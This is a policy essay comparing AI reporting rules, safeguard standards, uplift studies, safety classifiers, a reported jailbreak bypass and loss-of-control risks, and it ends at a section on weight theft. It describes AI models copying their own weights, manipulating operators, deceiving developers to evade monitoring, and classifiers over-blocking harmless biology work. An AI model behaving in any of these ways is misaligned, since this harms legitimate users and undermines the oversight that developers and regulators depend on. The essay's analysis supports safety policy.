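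Under the rule, a developer would email BIS each year on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The email would have to identify any training run above 10^26 operations that the developer was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. This first message would need nothing else, so a single sentence might be enough. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to file on the same dates.

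BIS would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 calendar days to answer them. They had to cover four topics:

- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company did about them;
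- anything else that bears on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

Only the first topic concerns future activity. Developers can report on the third only once they have a model to test. The government specifically wanted to know whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to build, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. The fourth topic let BIS ask about nearly anything.

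If a filing was incomplete, the developer had 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time BIS found the new version incomplete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the developer had seven days to respond but could request more time. BIS set no deadline for sending its questions.

A company that had filed once had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. A developer whose last notice was in October 2025 would have kept confirming until July 2027. Without these confirmations, officials could not tell whether a company that stopped filing had stopped training or stopped complying. The confirmations would not have helped them interpret silence from a company that had never filed.

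BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and clusters. Zero was plausible because the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two weeks of one person's work per quarter. This labour costs very little compared with a frontier training run.

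### A run that begins between two notices

Suppose a company files its notice on 15 July with no new run planned. On 20 July it decides to train a model with 10^26 operations or just over, and the run starts on 1 August. The next notice is due on 15 October, so the government first hears of the run 75 days after it starts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Quarterly notice; no run planned |
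| 20 July | Company decides on the run |
| 1 August | Training starts |
| 15 October | First notice that mentions the run; BIS sends questions the same day |
| About 5 November | Training ends, if the company uses 30,000 H100 chips |
| 14 November | Answers due |
| 28 November | Corrected answers due, if BIS rejected the first set at once |
| 5 December | Clarifications due, if BIS asked for them at once |

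Even if BIS replies the same day each time, the detailed answers arrive after training has finished. With 100,000 of the same chips, the run would take about 29 days and end on 30 August, more than six weeks before the government knew it had started.

A company that had settled its plans by 15 April would have had to report the same run 108 days before it started. Quarterly notice can therefore come up to six months before a run or up to three months after it begins, depending on when the company decides. Late notice may be less of a problem for the largest runs than the example suggests, because a company that needs new buildings and power contracts must plan much more than 12 days ahead. It is a more serious problem when a company switches chips it already has from one project to another, or decides to extend a reinforcement-learning run because the early results look good.

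Requiring notice before each run would close the gap but could delay training. If the law required 30 days' notice, the company in the example could not start until 19 August, 18 days later than it wanted. The law would also have to define a run precisely enough to settle whether a restart or a change of plan halfway through needs a new notice. Quarterly reporting dates do not delay runs. BIS proposed them to get timely information while helping companies plan and limiting their burden, and it asked for comments on the schedule.

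Two of the replies addressed the gap between filings. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) argued that important developments can happen within days and that companies should report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for reports outside the quarterly schedule to capture rapid breakthroughs. Both suggestions concern unexpected developments more than planned training, so under the one-week rule the run in the example would still go unreported until 15 October unless the half-trained model showed an unforeseen dangerous ability.

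Chaudhry also wanted companies to hand over raw red-team data, including the outliers that testers usually discard, along with anonymous profiles of the testers. If a model gave useless answers about a pathogen in 99 attempts and a good one in the hundredth, an average would hide the good one. Both organisations wanted employees to have a way to report directly to BIS, in case a company's official answers left something out.

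The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and two months later President Trump revoked the order it was written to carry out. The January survey was therefore the only part of the scheme that companies had to answer. BIS's authority to conduct it came from an older statute, the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not affect. On the department's reading of that statute, it could survey developers again without a new rule.

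### The European notice

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, after a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

The company that decided on its run on 20 July would have to notify the Commission by 3 August, two days after training began and 73 days before the American notice. A company that plans further ahead would have to notify before the run starts. The two weeks start when the company knows its plans, so it gains nothing by deciding just after a filing date. It could still delay a firm decision about the run's size, and officials would struggle to prove when it knew.

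The notice must contain information showing that the model meets or will meet the threshold. A company might satisfy this with little more than a compute estimate, which is much less than the four topics in the American rule. The developer can use the same notice to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The duty to notify depends on putting the model on the European market, so a model kept for purely internal purposes can fall outside it.

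### What the FRONTIER Act would have developers report

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would describe the company rather than the training it plans. It would list the company's names, offices, owners and three people to contact. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. The developer would renew the statement every year, and sooner if the details changed or if it transferred ownership of a model. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day.

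Officials would learn whom to call and whether a foreign investor holds a stake, but not what the company is training or when. A new developer might not register before its first run, because a company becomes a frontier developer only once it has started to train a frontier model, and it then has 90 days to register (longer if the Act is less than a year old). If the run in the example were the company's first, and the company already met the financial tests, its statement would be due on 30 October, less than a week before training ended.

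The bill would also require a large developer to submit a confidential report at least every three months, unless it agrees on another schedule with the Under Secretary. The report would summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models internally. It would cover months of internal use that a rule about releases would miss, but not plans for future models, because their internal use cannot be assessed before they exist. California's SB 53 already requires a similar summary, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

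Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. Any frontier developer, large or not, would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The term covers unauthorised access to the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. For most incidents, SB 53 allows 15 days rather than 72 hours.

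The bill may not require a developer to report the theft of a partly trained model. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a thief copied a model's weights halfway through a planned run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the model would have used only 0.75 × 10^26. On a literal reading, it would not yet be a frontier model, and the theft would not be a reportable incident. A court might read the definition more broadly, but adding a few words on models still in training would settle the question.

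### Reports on automated AI research

In a blueprint published on 10 August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes adding reports on the share of a developer's research that AI systems do themselves. The proposal adapts the quarterly reports that American companies file for investors and the short notices they file when something important happens in between.

Each quarter, a developer would report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of its computing power used by AI systems working autonomously on each kind of research. Its own estimates, such as the hours of human work the systems replaced, would only supplement these figures. It would also report how much of the systems' output people review, and whether those reviewers have the time and information to catch a problem. If automation changed materially between quarterly reports, the developer would have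 to file a notice within four business days of discovering the change.

ARI singles out this subject because automated research could speed up progress in every other risk area, and because human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems that improve AI will produce runaway acceleration or soon stall, and the companies hold the evidence. The reports would not announce particular training runs, but they might give earlier warning than a list of runs would, if a company's research changes greatly before the resulting model appears. A framework of this kind was still under discussion in late October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

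The table applies each duty to the run that a company decides on on 20 July and begins on 1 August.

| Duty | When a report is due | Reveals a planned run? | First report of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule (never in force) | Four fixed dates a year | Yes, if the plan exists by then | 15 October |
| EU AI Act | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will pass 10^25 | Yes | 3 August at the latest |
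| FRONTIER Act, registration | Within 90 days of becoming a large developer, then yearly | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act, internal-use summary | Every three months | No | After staff begin to use the model |
| FRONTIER Act, incident report | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | No | Only if something goes wrong |
| ARI blueprint | Quarterly, and four business days after a material change | Not directly | None that names the run |

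### What early notice would be good for

The main benefit of telling the government about a training run before it starts is time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says developers should report, among other things, their current and upcoming training runs, though only to governments and not to other companies. Its ten authors include Google DeepMind staff, so the idea has some support inside the industry. Developers would describe a run's design, compute, data and training goals. For biology, they would also report every biological dataset used in training and any method meant to strengthen the model's biological skills. A developer knows most of this before the run starts.

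If an agency learned in April that a training run starting in August would use a large collection of virology data, it would have more than six months before the model was finished. In that time it could find testers with security clearances, write test questions and agree with the company on when to run them. This preparation would help the testing that already takes place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites agreements on national security testing that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. For cyber risks, the agencies that protect government networks could fix old weaknesses before attackers had AI help in finding them.

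A duty to report training runs would also back up companies' promises to pause. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI that month joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development and paused the training of its most capable models. Without a reporting duty, the government has little more than the companies' word that they have paused. If reporting were required, a company that broke its pledge by training in secret would also be breaking the law.

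Supporters of early notice tend to overlook that it gives the size of a training run, and perhaps its data, but not what the model will be able to do. In 2024 such notices would have been rare. If the leading companies always have a run large enough to require notice under way, officials learn almost nothing from a notice confirming it. The useful information would be what has changed, such as a run five times larger than the company's last one or a new emphasis on chemistry. A good rule would require developers to report those changes and let routine notices be short.

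### The legal basis

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to help the president direct industry for national defence. BIS relied on a section of the act that lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Critics object that a law about military supply is a poor basis for supervising chatbots.

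The department said in the Federal Register notice that makers of aircraft, tanks, spy satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need frontier models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models and whether to encourage more. The armed forces could not depend on a model that was unreliable or that an enemy could disable, so officials also needed test results and details of security. Adversaries might also use the models to build weapons, and the defence industry had to be ready.

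This reasoning works well for models that the armed forces might buy, but it is strained when applied to a terrorist who uses a public chatbot to make a pathogen, who would endanger the public whether or not any defence contractor uses AI. The department says its industrial surveys usually cover matters such as employment, supply chains and finances. The Bureau of Industry and Security also weakened its case by announcing that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds much more like safety regulation than an industrial survey, and the rule contained no such standards.

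In the department's favour, the statute is worded very broadly, its definition of national defence includes homeland security, and the department was only asking for information. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked. But the department's risk of losing had grown in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The objection applies only to this statute. Congress could pass a law that plainly requires notice, as the FRONTIER Act would for its own reporting duties.

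### A store of secrets

Under the 2024 rule, one office would have held every leading American developer's training plans, which already interest spies, along with descriptions of how each developer guards its model weights. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but the rule would have had developers send their first notices to an ordinary email address. Companies also worry that a leak could show competitors what they plan to build.

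The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies tell them unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. This prevents journalists and competitors from obtaining the information through records requests, but it doesn't protect the information from hackers.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to restrict incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. But the bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, covers only material from a separate scheme of independent assessments. Incident reports and summaries would have to rely on that Act's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive both the reports and the summaries, which would create more copies that someone could steal.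 ARI would keep its filings confidential, exempt trade secrets from records requests and publish summaries only on safety, testing and oversight.

Kolt and colleagues accept that malicious actors could intercept the reports. They suggest that governments handle them with the same level of security that experts recommend to developers, and that a report on a dangerous biological ability, for example, should go only to the agencies that need it. A government can also collect less. A first notice with only the expected compute, the starting date and a contact would be of little use to a spy, and officials could read the sensitive details at the company's offices without taking copies. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers impose such conditions on their outside auditors. These measures would answer most of the objection to early notice, but not the objection to the 2024 rule's detailed questionnaires,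 at least not without a much safer way to send and store the answers.

### Paperwork without power

The last objection comes partly from people who want stricter regulation. Under its rule, BIS could question a company until the answers were complete, but it had no power to change the company's safeguards or delay its run. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a similar complaint about recent voluntary agreements in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They argue that transparency alone is not enough, and that the government should set binding standards to go with it.

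On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It has the same weakness. Its steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's own directors to consider the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

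One reply is that information can be useful to a government even without power over the developer. An agency can repair its own networks or train its own testers without anyone's permission. Reporting may also improve safety testing, because a developer that has to describe its tests has a reason to run good ones. But Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously, since a bad result could later be used against them in court. They propose legal protection for companies that report. ARI proposes a narrower protection, under which no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but reporting a problem would not shield it from liability for the harm.

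These replies all depend on someone competent reading the reports. Kolt and colleagues list what a government recipient needs, including secure systems, technical expertise, the independence to act impartially, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They say governments still have to build this combination, which will take time and skilled people. By BIS's estimate, the 2024 rule would have produced at most 15 sets of answers a quarter, so receiving the reports could take few resources. It would be harder to hire people who can tell from those answers that a planned run is unusual and can act on it within weeks.

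## What would count as a sufficient safeguard against weaponisation?

No American law in force sets a minimum level of protection against weaponisation for models. Under California's law, large developers write their own standards, as they will in New York and Illinois from January 2027. Two federal bills contain a general test. In the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which lapsed in January 2025, the test was how much a model adds to what people can already do. In the FRONTIER Act, now before the House, it is how a model's benefits compare with its risk of causing a catastrophe. A model could pass one test and fail the other, and in a close case the available measurements would probably not show whether it passed either.

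### Added risk or net benefit

The 2024 bill, whose text is in AGORA, starts from a baseline risk, which is how capable a person would be of creating a cyber threat, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) one, if no covered frontier model were available to help. A new office in the Department of Commerce would have set that baseline and designed an evaluation to test whether a model's outputs raised the risk above it. The office would also have written standard rubrics for judging whether safeguards were sufficient. Developers would have run the evaluation and sent the results to the office, which could review them before the model's release.

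The bill also provided for compulsory standards on red-teaming and other protective techniques during development, including the choice of training data. The office had a year to write all the standards, and the bill left it to decide how much added risk is too much and whose ability counts. The choice of whose ability counts matters because a model that adds almost nothing for a trained virologist may add a great deal for a first-year student.

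Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (A fall in share prices is not property damage.) The incident must involve at least one of the following:

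- the model gives help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

An independent assessor would apply this test only to the very large developers. Other large developers would set their own risk thresholds within federal minimum requirements.

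Suppose a company finishes a model called Alder. Experts put the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with a pathogen at 1 in 10,000 without Alder and 3 in 10,000 with it. They also expect medicines discovered with Alder's help to save 500 lives a year. Under the 2024 bill, the office would see that the risk had tripled and, if it used a strict rubric, would fail the model without counting the 500 lives saved each year.

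Under the FRONTIER Act, whether a safeguard is sufficient would depend on how many people the attack might kill. Alder adds 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack.

| Deaths in one attack | Expected extra deaths a year | Result under the benefit-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | Passes easily |
| 2.5 million | 500 | Benefits and risk are equal |
| 10 million | 2,000 | Fails |

Nobody knows which row is right. The two tests can also give the opposite results. If a later version of Alder gave no help with weapons but sometimes copied itself to outside computers against instructions, it could fail under the FRONTIER Act but would pass the 2024 test, because the bill barred the office from requiring tests for any other risk.

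Another weakness of the benefit-risk test is that it compares total benefits with total risk. If Alder's benefits exceeded its risk without any filter on its answers, the company would pass without one, even if a cheap filter would remove most of the danger. Regulators of other hazards often consider whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost instead. The federal minimum requirements might make up for this weakness, depending on how the Under Secretary wrote them.

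Both bills also have to account for other companies' models. The 2024 baseline leaves out frontier models but includes smaller ones, so it would have risen as small models improved. The FRONTIER Act disregards information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. That exception seems meant to stop a developer from excusing a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives it too. However, the weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available" and has no such exception, so a developer could argue that the clause doesn't cover help a rival's public chatbot also gives.

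### How to measure uplift

Both tests need an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. The oldest method is red-teaming by weapons specialists, who also judge how good the model's help is. This finds problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous answer is possible without showing that people in general gain anything from the model. It is also hard to interpret a result in which testers find nothing dangerous. MIRI told the senators in 2024 that there was no scientific way to confirm that testers had drawn out everything a model could do.

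Question sets are cheaper, and a developer can run them as soon as a model exists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. But the score measures only the model's performance, and a novice using it may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight collections relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They compared working with several leading models to having only ordinary internet search. Ten participants from non-scientific fields alternated between the two conditions, while 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds each worked under only one. With models, the novices were 4.16 times more accurate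 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had no models on three of the four collections with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

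Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI. Participants received objectives but no instructions. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

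This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In cell culture, where many more succeeded, the rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no benefit and a benefit that would worry most officials.

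The two studies are compatible. Models gave the novices knowledge but much less of the skill that comes from watching and doing, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models in the trial are about a year and a half old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study that covered all four CBRN categories. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for imaginary scenarios, with either an unreleased model or internet search only, and 67 specialists scored the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. Some participants wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model the next. In every category, specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in between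 19% and 69% of cases, but the model produced material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model against requests about radiological weapons and updated its content filter. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the limit.

The study is also the best available example of a rubric, and it shows how much the verdict depends on the rubric's details. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if an average score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both held for new plans as well as revised ones. In the chemical category, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but that alone did not count. For scores that were probabilities, a tenth of the scale is ten percentage points, so an attack's estimated chance of success could rise from 2% to 11%, more than fivefold, and still count as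 immaterial. Alder, which tripled a very small risk, would pass easily. The 2024 bill would have left the government to choose between a rubric like this one and one based on ratios.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company wanted to know what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. That is a fair question for a release decision, but if every developer uses the last model as its baseline, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no single trial detects. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and Reflection treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

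Nearly all these participants were novices, who may be the wrong people to study. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, and experts may use a model to work in a neighbouring field. Developers have begun to worry about these more skilled users. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not reach the company's threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

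Cyber ability is easier to measure because the model can attempt the attack itself on a test network. On exercises such as writing code to exploit a software flaw, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of its earlier Opus 4.8, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, the model that had worried officials in April. Testers can also measure the safeguards directly by running the same exercises with them on and off. With them on, Mythos 5's performance fell to about the level of Opus 4.8. These scores do not measure how much more a criminal could do with the model than with existing hacking tools, and there have been far fewer controlled trials with people for cyberattacks than for biology.

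### Four layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards because no single one catches everything. Anthropic, which has described its safeguards in unusual detail, offers one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available to approved organisations.

Refusal training changes a model's weights. During fine-tuning, the developer shows the model examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The protection works wherever the model runs and adds no computation per question. Its main limit is that the model sees only text, so it can't tell whether a question about how a virus enters lung cells comes from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. A model that refuses both is useless to the researcher. Determined users can sometimes get a model to answer anyway, and anyone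 who holds the weights can remove the training. For these reasons, MIRI told the senators that refusal training was not sufficient and recommended monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, while warning that this too would be imperfect.

**Classifiers** do that monitoring. They are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read the user's request and the model's answer and estimate whether either is dangerous. If the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer. Fable 5 then sends the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can reply with less added risk.

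A stricter classifier stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, and this trade-off is harsh because real attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly stopping 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the developer relaxes the classifier until it wrongly stops only 0.1% of harmless requests, it will block about 1,000 of them, but perhaps 10 dangerous requests will get through instead of one.

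**Account monitoring** looks for patterns over time, because 50 related questions in a week might suggest a threat that a single question about a chemical supplier would not. To make this possible, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and promises not to train new models on it. Monitoring often detects misuse only after the user has the answer. A banned user may open another account, and each company sees only the conversations on its own service. Customers may also object to a company storing their confidential data.

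**Vetted access** makes what a model will help with depend on who the user is rather than what they ask. Anthropic gives cybersecurity firms and operators of critical software a version without the cyber safeguards. It planned a different version for a small number of biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. By November it had expanded both schemes, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in either field to apply. Vetting lets developers set stricter safeguards for everyone else. But it concentrates the most dangerous abilities among skilled people, who may gain the most from them, so a disloyal employee or a stolen password does more harm. It also favours large, well-known institutions over small laboratories without a reputation.

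If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. In practice the mistakes are related, because innocent-looking wording that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. If a request that gets past one layer has an even chance of getting past each of the others, one in 40 gets past all three. A legal standard based only on the number of layers would not account for this difference, so a regulator would have to test the combined system.

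### How well deployed classifiers perform

Before Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid contest looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic reported that they found none, though the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside tester found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message cyber requests, even when they were combined with 30 publicly known techniques for getting round safeguards.

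Testers have nonetheless bypassed such layers, including Fable 5's, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The government learned of one bypass from a report by Amazon researchers and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

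Anthropic's defence was in effect an argument about baseline risk. Several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 had, and at least eight could produce the one piece of attack code in the report. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic and its partners are now drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which would take account of:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
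- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

A shared scale would give governments a reason to treat similar cases alike. However, it uses weaker models as a baseline, which is lenient towards developers and closer to Reflection's approach than to either bill's.

Anthropic's caution inconvenienced ordinary users. At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both justified and wrongful blocks, but some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to stop requests that were probably harmless, and it acknowledged that Fable 5 would pass "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to the weaker model. A biology teacher would therefore be blocked far more often than a novelist. The new classifier that followed the June bypass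 also flagged more harmless programming work.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic had come to see most of the earlier blocks as unnecessary. The next version, Fable 5.1, was better at cyber tasks, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin there. Even so, it reported fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity bypass.

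Most of these figures come from the company that sells the model, and they leave out the number a regulator would most want, the share of dangerous requests that get through in daily use. Nobody can measure it directly, because a request that the classifiers miss looks like any other. Neither bill mentions wrongly blocked requests. Under the FRONTIER Act they would count indirectly, because refusing to help biologists reduces a model's benefits, but the 2024 bill gave the office no reason to consider them.

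### Prescribing measures or results

A law can require specific safeguards, or it can set a result and let developers decide how to reach it. The 2024 bill's standards for red-teaming and other techniques take the first approach. With specific requirements, an inspector can easily check whether a company has a classifier or has hired qualified testers, and a small developer knows when it has done enough.

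But such rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced a classifier within about three weeks of the June bypass and cut its biology blocks two months after launch. If a regulation had fixed the original settings, both changes might have needed an official amendment first. A company could also comply fully while using a poor classifier. Hong and colleagues similarly argue from their trial that biosecurity policy has to adapt through continuous testing and cannot rest on one judgement about current models.

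The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test avoids this problem by specifying only the result a developer must achieve. But catastrophes are so rare that no one can observe whether a developer has achieved it. The assessor must rely on estimates like those for Alder, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases can justify a great deal of risk. The bill does require the assessor to be independent of the industry and frameworks to draw on widely accepted practices. Both requirements help, but the assessor would still lack the probabilities needed to apply the test.

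A law could instead prescribe how to measure the result. It might require that qualified testers attack the whole system for a set number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, or that a trial with a published rubric show uplift below a set limit. It could cap wrongful blocks in the same way. Developers could still choose their safeguards, and inspectors would have a definite standard to check. The rubrics in the 2024 bill could have worked like this. This approach seems the most practical of the three, and it would also make companies' claims comparable, which they are not now. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no developer's model report met a common set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

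Developers may build safeguards that pass the official test but do little to prevent weaponisation. To avoid this, regulators would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often, but trials with people are slow. The laboratory study ran for eight weeks and appeared six months after it ended, by which time the models it used were no longer the best available.

### Should the list include loss of control?

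The senators' framework was limited to four kinds of misuse. MIRI's main recommendation in May 2024 was to add the risk that a model causes a catastrophe on its own, even when its users mean well. Its examples were a model launching a cyberattack to gain resources, copying its own weights out of the company or manipulating the people who run it. MIRI cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023, as mild evidence that developers cannot fully predict their systems. Because this danger comes from the model itself, it can arise during training or internal use, and MIRI wanted testing to start then.

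The senators did not adopt the idea, and their December 2024 bill would not have let the new office require such tests.

There is a reasonable case for the short list. The government already employs weapons specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer, but no agency has comparable experience with models that escape control. Limiting the office's remit may also win votes from legislators who fear a general AI regulator. MIRI itself accepts that testing for loss of control is much harder than testing for misuse. Testers need to know the full range of what the model could do, rather than only what a person can get from it.

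MIRI replies that the difficulty is a reason to begin the research before models become more capable. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily promised to test for these risks, so the subject was not unusual. Later legislators have mostly sided with MIRI, and the FRONTIER Act would require assessors to examine internal use as well as public release.

MIRI has the stronger argument on scope, because safeguards against weaponisation do little about loss of control. There may be no malicious requests for classifiers to detect, and vetting users does not help if the user is an honest employee. But simply adding loss of control to the 2024 bill would not have worked. The bill's baseline is what a person could do without the model, and no such baseline exists for a model that acts against everyone's wishes.

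The benefit-risk test can in principle include the danger if someone can estimate its probability, but current model tests are far from providing that estimate. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in an automated assessment, about the same as Opus 4.8. That result describes how the model usually behaves in test scenarios, whereas the FRONTIER Act concerns a single failure that kills more than 50 people.

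## How can a model be stolen, and what would stop the thief?

A thief can steal a model by copying its weights, and because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice. Developers defend the weights by letting fewer people and machines read them, encrypting them and limiting how fast data can leave the building. These measures make theft much harder for criminals and disloyal employees but might not stop the most capable states. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining the weights, by using the model's answers to train another.

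### Why thieves would want the weights

GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024). A rival rebuilding either model would need the data, chips and training methods. A thief with the weights needs only hardware to run them on and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

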